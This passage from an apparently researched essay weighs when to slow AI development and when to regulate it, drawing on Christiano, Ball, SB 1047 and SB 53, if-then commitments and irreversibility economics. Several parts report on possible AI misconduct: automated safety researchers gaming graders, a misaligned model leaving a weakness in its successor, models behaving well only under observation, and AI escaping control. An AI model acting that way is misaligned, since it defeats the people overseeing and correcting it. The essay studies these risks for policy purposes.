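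Over the same two months, he also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds. He has no mathematical model behind these numbers and described any such figure as subjective. His estimate of the chance of losing control within a year appears to have more than doubled between September and November, so it could fall just as quickly if the next measurements show less progress than expected.

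### Why the brakes have to come first

Christiano concludes that development should probably slow now, because the ability to stop later does not yet exist. He expects companies to lose control of their systems at some point during an intelligence explosion unless they slow down. He thinks slowing down by then would require great sacrifices.

Part of the reason is that if a company built an extremely powerful model and held it back for safety, spies could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the methods that produced it. The company would then have a rival just as strong and perhaps less careful, and might feel unable to wait any longer. Christiano adds that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too weak for them to notice in time when things start to go wrong.

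He would therefore have the leading companies pause their search for better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. His third lecture covered what else is needed, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Clark reproduces an industry statement with a similar idea, which the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence backed. Its signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

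The stronger of the argument's two parts is that secure data centres, competent inspectors and agreed rules all take time to put in place, so a company or government that expects to need them at some point should start early. This holds even for someone who thinks the danger is ten years off, because wasting some money on unused safeguards is better than getting them too late to be of any use.

This doesn't directly imply that AI progress must slow in the meantime, because a company can hire security engineers while other staff keep training models. Slowing down helps only if the brakes would otherwise come too late. That seems very likely if there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, but on the slower forecasts companies could finish the work without a pause. Christiano's case for slowing down therefore depends on his forecast, or at least on one much closer to his than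 to the median expert's.

Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, has a different doubt, about theft. He thinks people worry far too much that rivals would catch up by ordinary means if the leading companies paused, and he considers theft the more serious problem. In his view, it is apparently impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs across the data centres of three large cloud companies, while a model kept inside its developer's own systems has at least some chance. If he is right, a pause "until the weights are secure" could last indefinitely for any model on general sale, so anyone proposing one would have to say what level of security is enough.

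### Companies with more money and more to lose

Competition might also make companies harder to slow down, since one that holds back alone risks losing ground to its rivals. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

The sums at stake have grown quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for the following year, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. By the end of July 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, Reuters reported, citing one source. In early November the company was preparing a public share offering that KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described as possibly the biggest ever. Four large technology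 companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres whose cost they have to recoup.

Boeing shows how commercial pressure can defeat self-regulation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that the company was trying to catch up with Airbus when it hid the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing was already a very large listed company with an experienced regulator, so size alone evidently did not make it careful.

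The companies may use their money in politics too. In October 2025 the analyst Anton Leicht argued that AI safety advocates would lose bargaining power each year, partly because the industry had started funding super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. He wanted advocates to accept a deal soon, in which Congress would regulate frontier AI and override many state laws. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought Leicht exaggerated the threat from super PACs. He noted that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC had a fearsome reputation, but there was little evidence it had swung elections.

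A year later, Hashim looks closer to the truth. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira cites a New York Times report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a second $25 million donation to an AI super PAC. Voters then gave control of Congress to the party more inclined to regulate AI. The industry's critics gained ground even though the industry had far more money in 2026 than in 2025.

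That is only one year, and it followed an unusually alarming summer. Investors and customers who depend on AI could still become a powerful lobby once the alarm fades. But growth can also help regulators, because listed companies must tell shareholders about serious risks and very large data centres are hard to hide. So the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for automated research. Commercial pressure to keep going has clearly grown, but political resistance to stopping has not.

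### Technical conditions that may not last

AI systems may become harder to study as they change. Developers can read much of the reasoning that current models write out before acting, but that check would weaken if later models reasoned in a form people could not follow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow.

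New tools may replace the old ones, since researchers are also learning to inspect what happens inside a model. Some experiments on today's models will soon be impossible, but they are urgent only if their results will still hold for later systems or if they help developers preserve the conditions that make such experiments possible. Researchers lose nothing important if they miss the chance to learn something that applies only to today's models.

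### Leaving safety work to AI

A government or donor could accept all of this and still prefer to wait, because AI may soon do much of the safety research itself. If thousands of automated researchers can do in a month what the whole field now does in years, a human researcher's work in 2026 will add very little. In the formula for the cost of delay, this would be a very large growth in resources.

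AI companies are partly relying on AI systems to find a way to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. According to Patel, Christiano expects fixes for cheating and better automatic graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to control superintelligence. Irving told Reed that the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

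*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, makes the optimistic claim in its title. Mitigating a failure is a promising job to give to AI, since researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves before and after a proposed fix. But reducing known failures is easier than establishing that a more capable model has no serious ones left, so success at mitigation would not by itself justify leaving that harder task to AI.

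METR's findings at Anthropic support the same conclusion. The doubled pace applies to tasks where a researcher can specify what success looks like. Much safety work fits that description, such as writing tests or running many versions of an experiment. It is much harder to specify what would show that a model has learned the intended goal, rather than only behaving well while people are watching.

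AI can help safety work and still leave it further behind. Suppose that dangerous AI and an adequate safety method each need four more years at today's speed. If AI doubles the speed of both, both arrive in two years and the safety method is still ready in time. If AI doubles only the speed of capabilities research, dangerous AI arrives in two years, when the safety method is only half finished. METR measured how fast Anthropic's capabilities improve, which doesn't show whether the company's safety work has kept up.

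Companies also choose what their automated researchers work on. A company in a close race has a strong reason to use its computing power to build a better model, especially if its safety research produces nothing it can sell. Leaving safety research to AI therefore requires a company to reserve enough computing power for it when that power would be most valuable for other work.

Some steps will stay slow whatever AI can do. If a fifth of the four years goes to people checking results, repeating crucial experiments or persuading a regulator, the work would still take a little over 13 months with everything else sped up tenfold, and almost ten months even if AI did everything else instantly. The plan works only if the first AI systems able to do the research arrive at least that long before the first ones able to escape control. If the acceleration METR measured continues, that gap may be much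 shorter.

The results also have to be trustworthy. Automated safety researchers get the same kind of training that taught other models to cheat for high scores, and they might produce work that impresses a grader without making anything safer. A misaligned one could deliberately leave a weakness in its successor. Christiano expects people to rely on AI to review other AI systems, but this helps only if the reviewer is honest and does not share the faults of the system it reviews.

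People can check some of an AI's safety research without trusting the AI. They can verify a proof, or train a hidden fault into a model and see whether the AI finds and removes it. A good record on planted faults would be real evidence, though natural faults may be harder to find. Most of all, researchers need evidence that the checks still work when the AI is more capable than the people checking it. In an early test of this problem, OpenAI had a weaker model supervise GPT-4, with mixed results.

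By December the dispute had widened to whether companies plan to hand over control to AI altogether. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to make companies report how much of their AI development they have automated. Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the backflip experiment, denied that there is a silent consensus for a handover. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Mowshowitz says that Barak's plan needs a limit on the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

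Even people who are optimistic about automated safety research have reason not to postpone all human safety research. Routine experiments can often wait until AI can do them more cheaply, but planted-fault tests and ways of supervising stronger models cannot, because people need them to judge whether the automated researchers' work is any good.

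## Waiting for evidence before making law

Researchers who start on a problem too early mostly waste their own time, but lawmakers who do so can impose pointless duties on a whole industry, and legislatures seldom repeal them. If lawmakers wait for proof that a technology is dangerous, however, that proof may come from a disaster.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many jobs, businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A strict law then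 would have dealt with dust. By the time smog and traffic deaths were obvious, people had built cities around driving.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and about 100 other experts described a similar "evidence dilemma" in the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025. They warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, if AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead. The California Assembly quoted this passage in an analysis of frontier AI legislation. The second report, in February 2026, repeated the dilemma.

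The two versions differ in why late action fails. In Collingridge's version, habits take years to become entrenched, so a government can still act when it sees the first clear harm. If AI's abilities leap suddenly, the first clear harm may already be catastrophic. Which version fits AI depends on whether the danger grows faster than a legislature can act.

### Ball's case against SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. The final version would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year.

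Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, began criticising SB 1047 the day after its text appeared. He later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and he now leads a team at OpenAI that studies possible futures. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill was premature. He said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, but he argued that lawmakers could then write a bill aimed at the actual danger. He expected that Congress would probably write it, and he thought Congress was better suited to the job than California.

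Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by then it would be too late. Ball thought this reply made sense only to someone who held three beliefs at once:

1. Future models will leap from causing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at roughly $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will properly control those models. Their developers might publish them openly or guard them badly, other companies might soon publish equally dangerous ones, or a malicious group might build its own.
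3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the first belief the most plausible, because a model that can help with cyberattacks at all might find valuable, badly defended targets. He doubted the second because companies that keep their models closed can watch how customers use them, and he thought only fanatics would knowingly publish a dangerous model for anyone to download. In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, which Shapira published, Ball said he suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the American government. He rejected the third belief outright.

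### What happened to the three beliefs

AI did not need a single leap to become dangerous. Test scores rose fairly steadily, but in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Ball said that models with frightening hacking abilities had arrived about when he expected, in late 2025 and early 2026. That was roughly a year and a half after his essay, which was about the longest period he had allowed for governments to notice.

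Ball's second belief was mostly right about open models and wrong about closed ones. He says open models now lag clearly behind the frontier, although Anton Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that today's frontier risks will eventually reach models that run on home computers if nobody intervenes. Ball had expected companies to catch customers who misused closed models, but the Hugging Face attack involved no customer, and no release that could have been refused.

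Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, Ball wrote that experts could not, or soon would not be able to, give robust assurances that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things (Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026)). Still, nobody has reported a frontier model causing damage on the scale that SB 1047 treated as catastrophic.

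As Ball predicted, governments responded to the attack. *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) describes two bills that members of Congress introduced in the weeks after it. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from a Democrat and a Republican who cited the attack as a reason for the bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed its position. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". But by the end of November, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI.

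Ball's list leaves out governments that are alarmed but still haven't finished making law, which was roughly the situation in 2026. Someone can therefore reject his third belief and still favour early legislation because lawmaking is slow.

### How Ball's position changed

About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that after using it he could see superhuman programming and mathematics coming. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball supported Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but lets them choose the measures. Shortly before the vote, Ball gave it a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September, according to Transformer's *California's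 latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

In the same interview, Ball said that waiting had done little harm, since there had been no catastrophic incident that SB 1047 would have prevented. That was true at the time. The attack on Hugging Face came ten months later. By then, SB 1047's requirement for outside audits would have been in force for half a year. Without it, developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, the deadline set by Trump's "SI Force". Waiting delayed this one measure by about a year, and nobody can say whether an auditor would have noticed the flaw in OpenAI's test.

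Wiener and the sponsors of New York's similar RAISE Act had put audits in their early drafts too. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, Ball wrote that legislators were probably right to remove them, because the drafts didn't settle who could audit or who would check the auditors' work. But he thought the time for independent verification would come within a year or two. He compared the new laws to a rule that made Walmart publish its accounts without anyone auditing them.

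Ball had moved further by September, as Berruezo (2026) reports in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. Ball had signed the AI employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter and wanted governments to work out how they could slow AI if they had to, though he feared they might use that power tyrannically. He also suggested holding back increases in intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers made models easier to monitor.

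He even wanted a law to stop AI systems from owning property, because he expects some to operate independently, earning money and buying their own computing power. Such systems were still mostly a prediction. In 2024 he had objected to SB 1047 partly because it would set a precedent for regulating technology on "almost entirely speculative risks".

Ball said in 2024 that he would change his mind when the evidence changed, and he did so within weeks of trying a new model, but a legislature needs much longer to respond to new evidence.

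### From first proposal to first duty

The table shows how long several AI laws took from the first proposal to the date companies had to comply. California's row starts with SB 1047 because SB 53 replaced it.

| Law | First proposed | Duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months, or 5 years 3 months to fines |
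| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028, after postponement | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2025 or 2026 | After passage in 2026 | Under 2 years to passage alone |

Ball's 6 to 18 months is shorter than the whole process took in California, New York or the EU. A government could be fully alert throughout that time and still have no law in force at the end. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than fifty-fold in the 23 months California needed.

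The EU's figures make legislation look slower than it has to be, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. But a law's timetable can also change after it passes. The high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, days before the deadline, as The National Law Review reported.

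California made good use of some of the time after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The veto led to a working group under three academics and policy experts. The group studied frontier models for about nine months and published its final report in June 2025, according to the California Senate. SB 53 drew on that work, and the state Senate approved an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Ball thought it healthy that a bill on catastrophic risk could pass without the kind of national uproar that SB 1047 caused.

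Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California Legislature lists the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which might exclude near misses. The resulting law was better informed and able to pass, but considerably weaker.

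Waiting for Congress could have drawbacks too. A 2026 federal bill would give outside verifiers real power over frontier companies, but it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

### What emergency action can do

Ball's argument depended on governments acting much faster in a crisis than they normally do. He pointed to the pandemic, when the American government took radical control over the economy and daily life within weeks. In March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion. If AI looked threatening enough, Ball wrote, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over every frontier company's computers and intellectual property.

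The pandemic also showed that a government can't do everything quickly. It could close businesses, send out money and order supplies because those steps needed little new knowledge. Companies produced vaccines in less than a year, but they built on decades of earlier research. In February 2020, when officials needed to know where the virus was, the government's first test kits were faulty and the country lost weeks. Emergency powers let a government use the trained staff and working tests it already has, but they can't immediately supply them if they are missing.

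The American government took emergency action on AI in 2026. According to Ball, it imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Around the same time, users lost access to Anthropic's model Fable, which he called the first time the AI capability available to them had declined. He attributed the government's reaction to a mix of real security concerns, politics and too little knowledge of frontier AI, and said the official explanation kept changing.

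Ball also thought such delays were very expensive. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that a company has only a few months to earn good money from a new model before competitors catch up, so every week the government holds the model back matters. He added that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only 100 approved customers.

Leicht has seen officials partly reverse many of these hasty measures, but he says something usually remains. Of these measures, Ball worried most about a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Intelligence agencies mostly run it and the details are secret, so the public might not know which models exist or what standards they have to meet. Bills go through hearings and amendments, which might have caught some of these problems.

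Ball has also changed his expectations about the most drastic option, which is for the government to commandeer the companies' computers. In June he accepted that it could do this but argued that it wouldn't, because the state and the companies now depend on each other. If he is right, this power, which he relied on in 2024, never offered much protection.

An emergency order can block customers' access to a product within hours. It does much less about a model that its developer keeps in-house, unless officials already know the model exists and have someone able to judge it. A plan that relies on emergency orders therefore needs some early legislation, at least to provide the government with information and inspectors.

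### Does concern rise with capability?

In late 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a broader reason to expect a response in time. He thought many AI disaster stories assumed that people would pay no attention. In one of them, an AI hacked a large computer cluster and the public forgot about it as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett found this implausible because he expected people to react much more strongly to harm from a strange technology that became more powerful every year.

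He expected public and official concern to grow as AI improved, because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI's abilities would grow noticeably over years rather than overnight, and people naturally care about not dying. He already had some evidence of this. Within a year, Britain had held its summit, prominent scientists had warned of extinction and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, even though AI was still fairly harmless.

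Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about bad rules than about having none. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. The act banned people from breaking digital locks even when they had a right to copy the material behind them, and some critics believe it discouraged research into computer security.

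The events of 2026 support his view of public attention. The Hugging Face attack closely resembled the story he had criticised, and people did not forget it. AI was still on many voters' minds in November.

But concern did not rise steadily with capability. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, although AI had improved a great deal since Biden signed it. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The proposal made even some on the right nervous, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The federal government grew less interested in restraining AI through most of 2025, even as models became more capable. Incidents seem to have done more than test scores to renew its interest.

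Barnett's forecast runs to 2035, so it may still come true. His argument is quite reassuring for anyone who expects dangerous AI around 2040, but less so for anyone who expects it in 2028, because a law first proposed after the July attack would take effect in about June 2028 if it moved as fast as California's.

### Promises to act later

An if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated danger sign appears, seems to offer a way out of the evidence dilemma. A company can decide on the measure now and carry it out only if the sign appears. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind published a list of abilities it would test for, including the ability to fully automate simple cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. A model with that ability might need stronger protections.

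In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for starting with rough commitments of this kind. He thought that careful, well-tested risk management for AI could take decades to develop. For instance, to estimate how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers might need to study a model that could really provide that help, and by then the danger would already exist. He didn't want to halt AI for that long or leave it without safeguards. He argued that companies should treat safety rules as they treat their products, releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it.

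Karnofsky would therefore judge a company more by how often it improves its policy than by how rigorous the first version is. He has disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He acknowledged that governments can't revise rules so easily. Each change to a law needs another political fight, and taking powers away from an agency is hard. He suggested laws that make companies publish their safety practices and submit to audits but let the companies decide the details. He also suggested public institutes that can hire experts but have few powers at first. SB 53 follows the first suggestion but doesn't require audits.

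In 2023 Anthropic made one of the best-known if-then commitments, promising to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had supported SB 53 by arguing that companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" (Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*). It then did something very similar itself. Karnofsky wanted companies to revise their policies when they learned that a test was badly designed or a threshold was in the wrong place. But a company can use the same freedom to withdraw a promise because keeping it would hurt the company. A promise to pause was always going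 to be hardest to keep in a close race, so that was when people most needed to be able to rely on it.

Later in the year, OpenAI paused part of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model, though neither company had to. Voluntary pauses still happened after the pledge ended, but outsiders could no longer predict them. That makes it much riskier for a legislature to wait, assuming that companies will stop in time.

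SB 53 was in force when Anthropic changed its policy, and it did not prevent the change. The law requires companies to follow the safety plans they publish, but it lets them rewrite those plans if they explain the change. It also does not provide for an independent check of compliance in advance. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and the two sides had no trusted body to settle the dispute. An if-then commitment needs someone outside the company to decide whether its condition has been met.

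### The cost of writing rules too soon

Computing thresholds are an example of rules that aged quickly. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and SB 53 uses the same number. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When legislators chose these numbers, the models trained with the most computing power were generally the most capable.

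Developers then found other ways to make models more capable, including letting them reason for longer before answering, as o1 did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which by its own tests roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Researchers usually estimate the computation needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters it uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For the model that R1 was built on, this gives:

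6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Ball told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds would "age really poorly". He would instead regulate companies by how much they spend on research and development. According to Wiblin's summary, this spending is tax-deductible, so companies record it accurately and are more likely to exaggerate it than to hide it.

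This mistake is fairly easy to correct. The European Commission can change the EU's number without a new act, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has been harder to correct. European officials drafted the act for systems with one specific purpose. When legislators added general-purpose models, they left the definition unchanged, although the new rules on models rely on it (Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*).

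Interest groups can also take over an institution after legislators create it. Ball fears that teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs are at risk would try to use a catastrophic-risk agency to keep AI out of their professions. Nevada and Illinois have already banned chatbots from providing mental health care. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an opinion piece against SB 53, compares the bill with earlier Californian regulation that led to long court battles and held back housing. Both arguments are good reasons to keep an early agency's powers narrow, though neither shows that a narrow disclosure law would have the same problems.

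Ball's best example of a rule that nobody can yet write well concerns AI that learns on the job. Legislators would have to assume how the AI learns, and if they assumed the wrong design, they would regulate the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to operate a digger it has never seen before. It might consult an enormous store of notes, in which case the model itself stays the same and existing safety tests still apply. Or it might change its own internal numbers as it learns, in which case a test before release would reveal little about the model a month later.

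Rob Wiblin replied that the situation will never be settled enough for a perfect law, so governments should pass something slightly early, watch how it works and revise it. That works for rules that legislators actually revise. Ball makes exceptions to waiting where people already understand the problem. For example, nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, but mathematicians know how they would do it and have developed codes to resist them, so governments were right to set standards years ahead. Ball also supports early transparency rules and whistleblower protection, because they would help however AI develops.

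## Acting or waiting when a choice cannot be undone

People on both sides of the argument about AI appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping society's options open. Those who would slow development point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies of it have spread. Those who would delay regulation make a similar argument about laws, which legislatures seldom repeal.

Both sides can cite the advice to keep options open because "waiting" has two meanings. It can mean holding AI back while people study it, or leaving companies free to build it while governments watch. A government can hardly do both, since companies go on building while it waits to regulate. The advice is therefore no help until someone works out which choice would be harder to undo.

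### The irreversibility effect

Economists first worked out the theory for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A government that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot bring the wilderness back after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should therefore develop the area only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year and named it the irreversibility effect.

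The effect occurs only when one choice is harder to undo than the other and people learn something useful before they choose again.

Suppose a company could scale up a new AI system now. If the system is safe, society gains 10. If it is dangerous, society loses 100 and cannot repair the damage. With a 5% chance of danger, the expected value of scaling up now is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

If the company waits for one period, the gain from a safe system drops to 8, because people go without it in the meantime. In return, researchers have a probability q of finding out whether the system is dangerous. If they find out, the company scales up only a safe system, which is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 on average. If they don't, it scales up anyway, which is worth 7.6 − 5 = 2.6. The expected value of waiting is:

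7.6q + 2.6(1 − q) = 2.6 + 5q

Waiting is better only if q is above 0.38. Even when the possible loss is permanent and ten times as large as the gain, waiting isn't justified if people would learn very little by waiting.

Permanence does matter, though. If people could repair four fifths of the damage, the loss would be 20 and scaling up now would be worth 8.5. Waiting would be worth at most 7.6, even if it were certain to reveal the truth, so the company should scale up now and repair what it can if something goes wrong.

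The answer also changes quickly with the chance of danger:

| Chance of danger | Value of scaling up now | Value of waiting | Chance of learning the truth that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 6.9 + q | None is high enough |
| 2% | 7.8 | 5.8 + 2q | Above 98% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.6 + 5q | Above 38% |
| 10% | −1 | 7.2q | Any |

In the last row, scaling up blindly does more harm than good on average, so the company shouldn't do it now or later. Waiting is still better than giving up if the company has any chance of learning the truth.

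So far the example assumes that waiting brings new information about the danger. Suppose instead that it brings none, but that running the system at a tenth of its full scale has a 60% chance of exposing any danger. If gains and losses shrink in proportion to scale, a trial followed by the sensible decision is worth about 5.5, compared with 4.5 for scaling up at once and 2.6 for waiting without a trial. The assumption that losses shrink in proportion is doubtful for AI. A trial of ten faulty cars can hurt only a limited number of people, but a single copy of a model that escapes its developer's control might make more copies.

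### Is deployment or regulation harder to undo?

Extinction is the only outcome of AI development that nobody could ever reverse, but other outcomes vary in how easily they can be undone. Within hours, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as users of Anthropic's Fable found out in 2026. It cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. It also can't make competitors forget a training method. Dependence builds up more slowly, but a hospital that has reorganised around an AI system may be unable to go back because too few of the workers it would need are left.

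Rules vary just as much in how easily they can be undone. Biden's order on AI safety lasted only until Trump took office, while the American ban on breaking digital locks has survived since 1998. A rule's effects can also outlast it. If a pause lets a rival country take the lead in AI, lifting the pause may not restore the lead. It also can't bring back a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI would have found.

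Climate economists ran into the same difficulty in the 1990s. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions before the damage is certain. But a power company that builds the wrong kind of plant can't get its money back, which favours waiting. Since both acting and waiting can have irreversible results, the theory alone can't show which is better.

For AI, the answer depends on the decision. Selling a hosted chatbot is easier to reverse than most laws, so the irreversibility effect supports waiting to regulate ordinary products. Publishing the weights of a very capable model, or training a model that could escape control, is harder to reverse than a law against doing so. A bad law does harm while it is in force, but legislators will still be able to repeal it.

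### What the economic models assume about learning

Economists have recently modeled this choice for AI and reached conflicting recommendations, mainly because they assume different things about where knowledge comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that speeds up economic growth but may also be capable of causing a disaster. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back afterwards. They assume society learns by waiting, since each year without bad news makes people more confident that the technology is safe, however little they use it. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption.

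In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Joshua Gans (2025) assumes learning by doing, meaning that regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. Slower adoption therefore delays that discovery. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, so the disagreement is about which assumptions are true. Gans's advice suits questions that people can answer only by using AI, such as how criminals exploit chatbots, while Acemoglu and Lensman's suits questions that researchers can answer by studying existing models. Neither helps much with the danger that AI more capable than people will stop obeying them.

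In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain. In the earlier example, a company that would bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm would value scaling up now at 8.5 and waiting at no more than 7.6, so it would never wait, however much society stood to learn.

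Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge. It forbids the company to go further and otherwise leaves it alone, without taxes or subsidies. The regulator learns more as time passes and the technology spreads, and adjusts the limit accordingly.

The speed limit gives the best possible guarantee. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than by controlling the technology directly, and the speed limit achieves the same result. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it must expect to benefit from its caution, perhaps because it has private bad news or expects to learn more soon. Society is more averse to the danger than the company is, so it benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has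 a finite number of possible levels, the regulator would sometimes want to change any other policy with this guarantee after starting it.

The guarantee holds whatever the company knows or wants, within the model's assumptions. The regulator still has to put a probability on how dangerous the technology is to set the limit. The model also has only one company, no foreign rival, and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce its rule perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature with hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal.

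*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each advance to arrive. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

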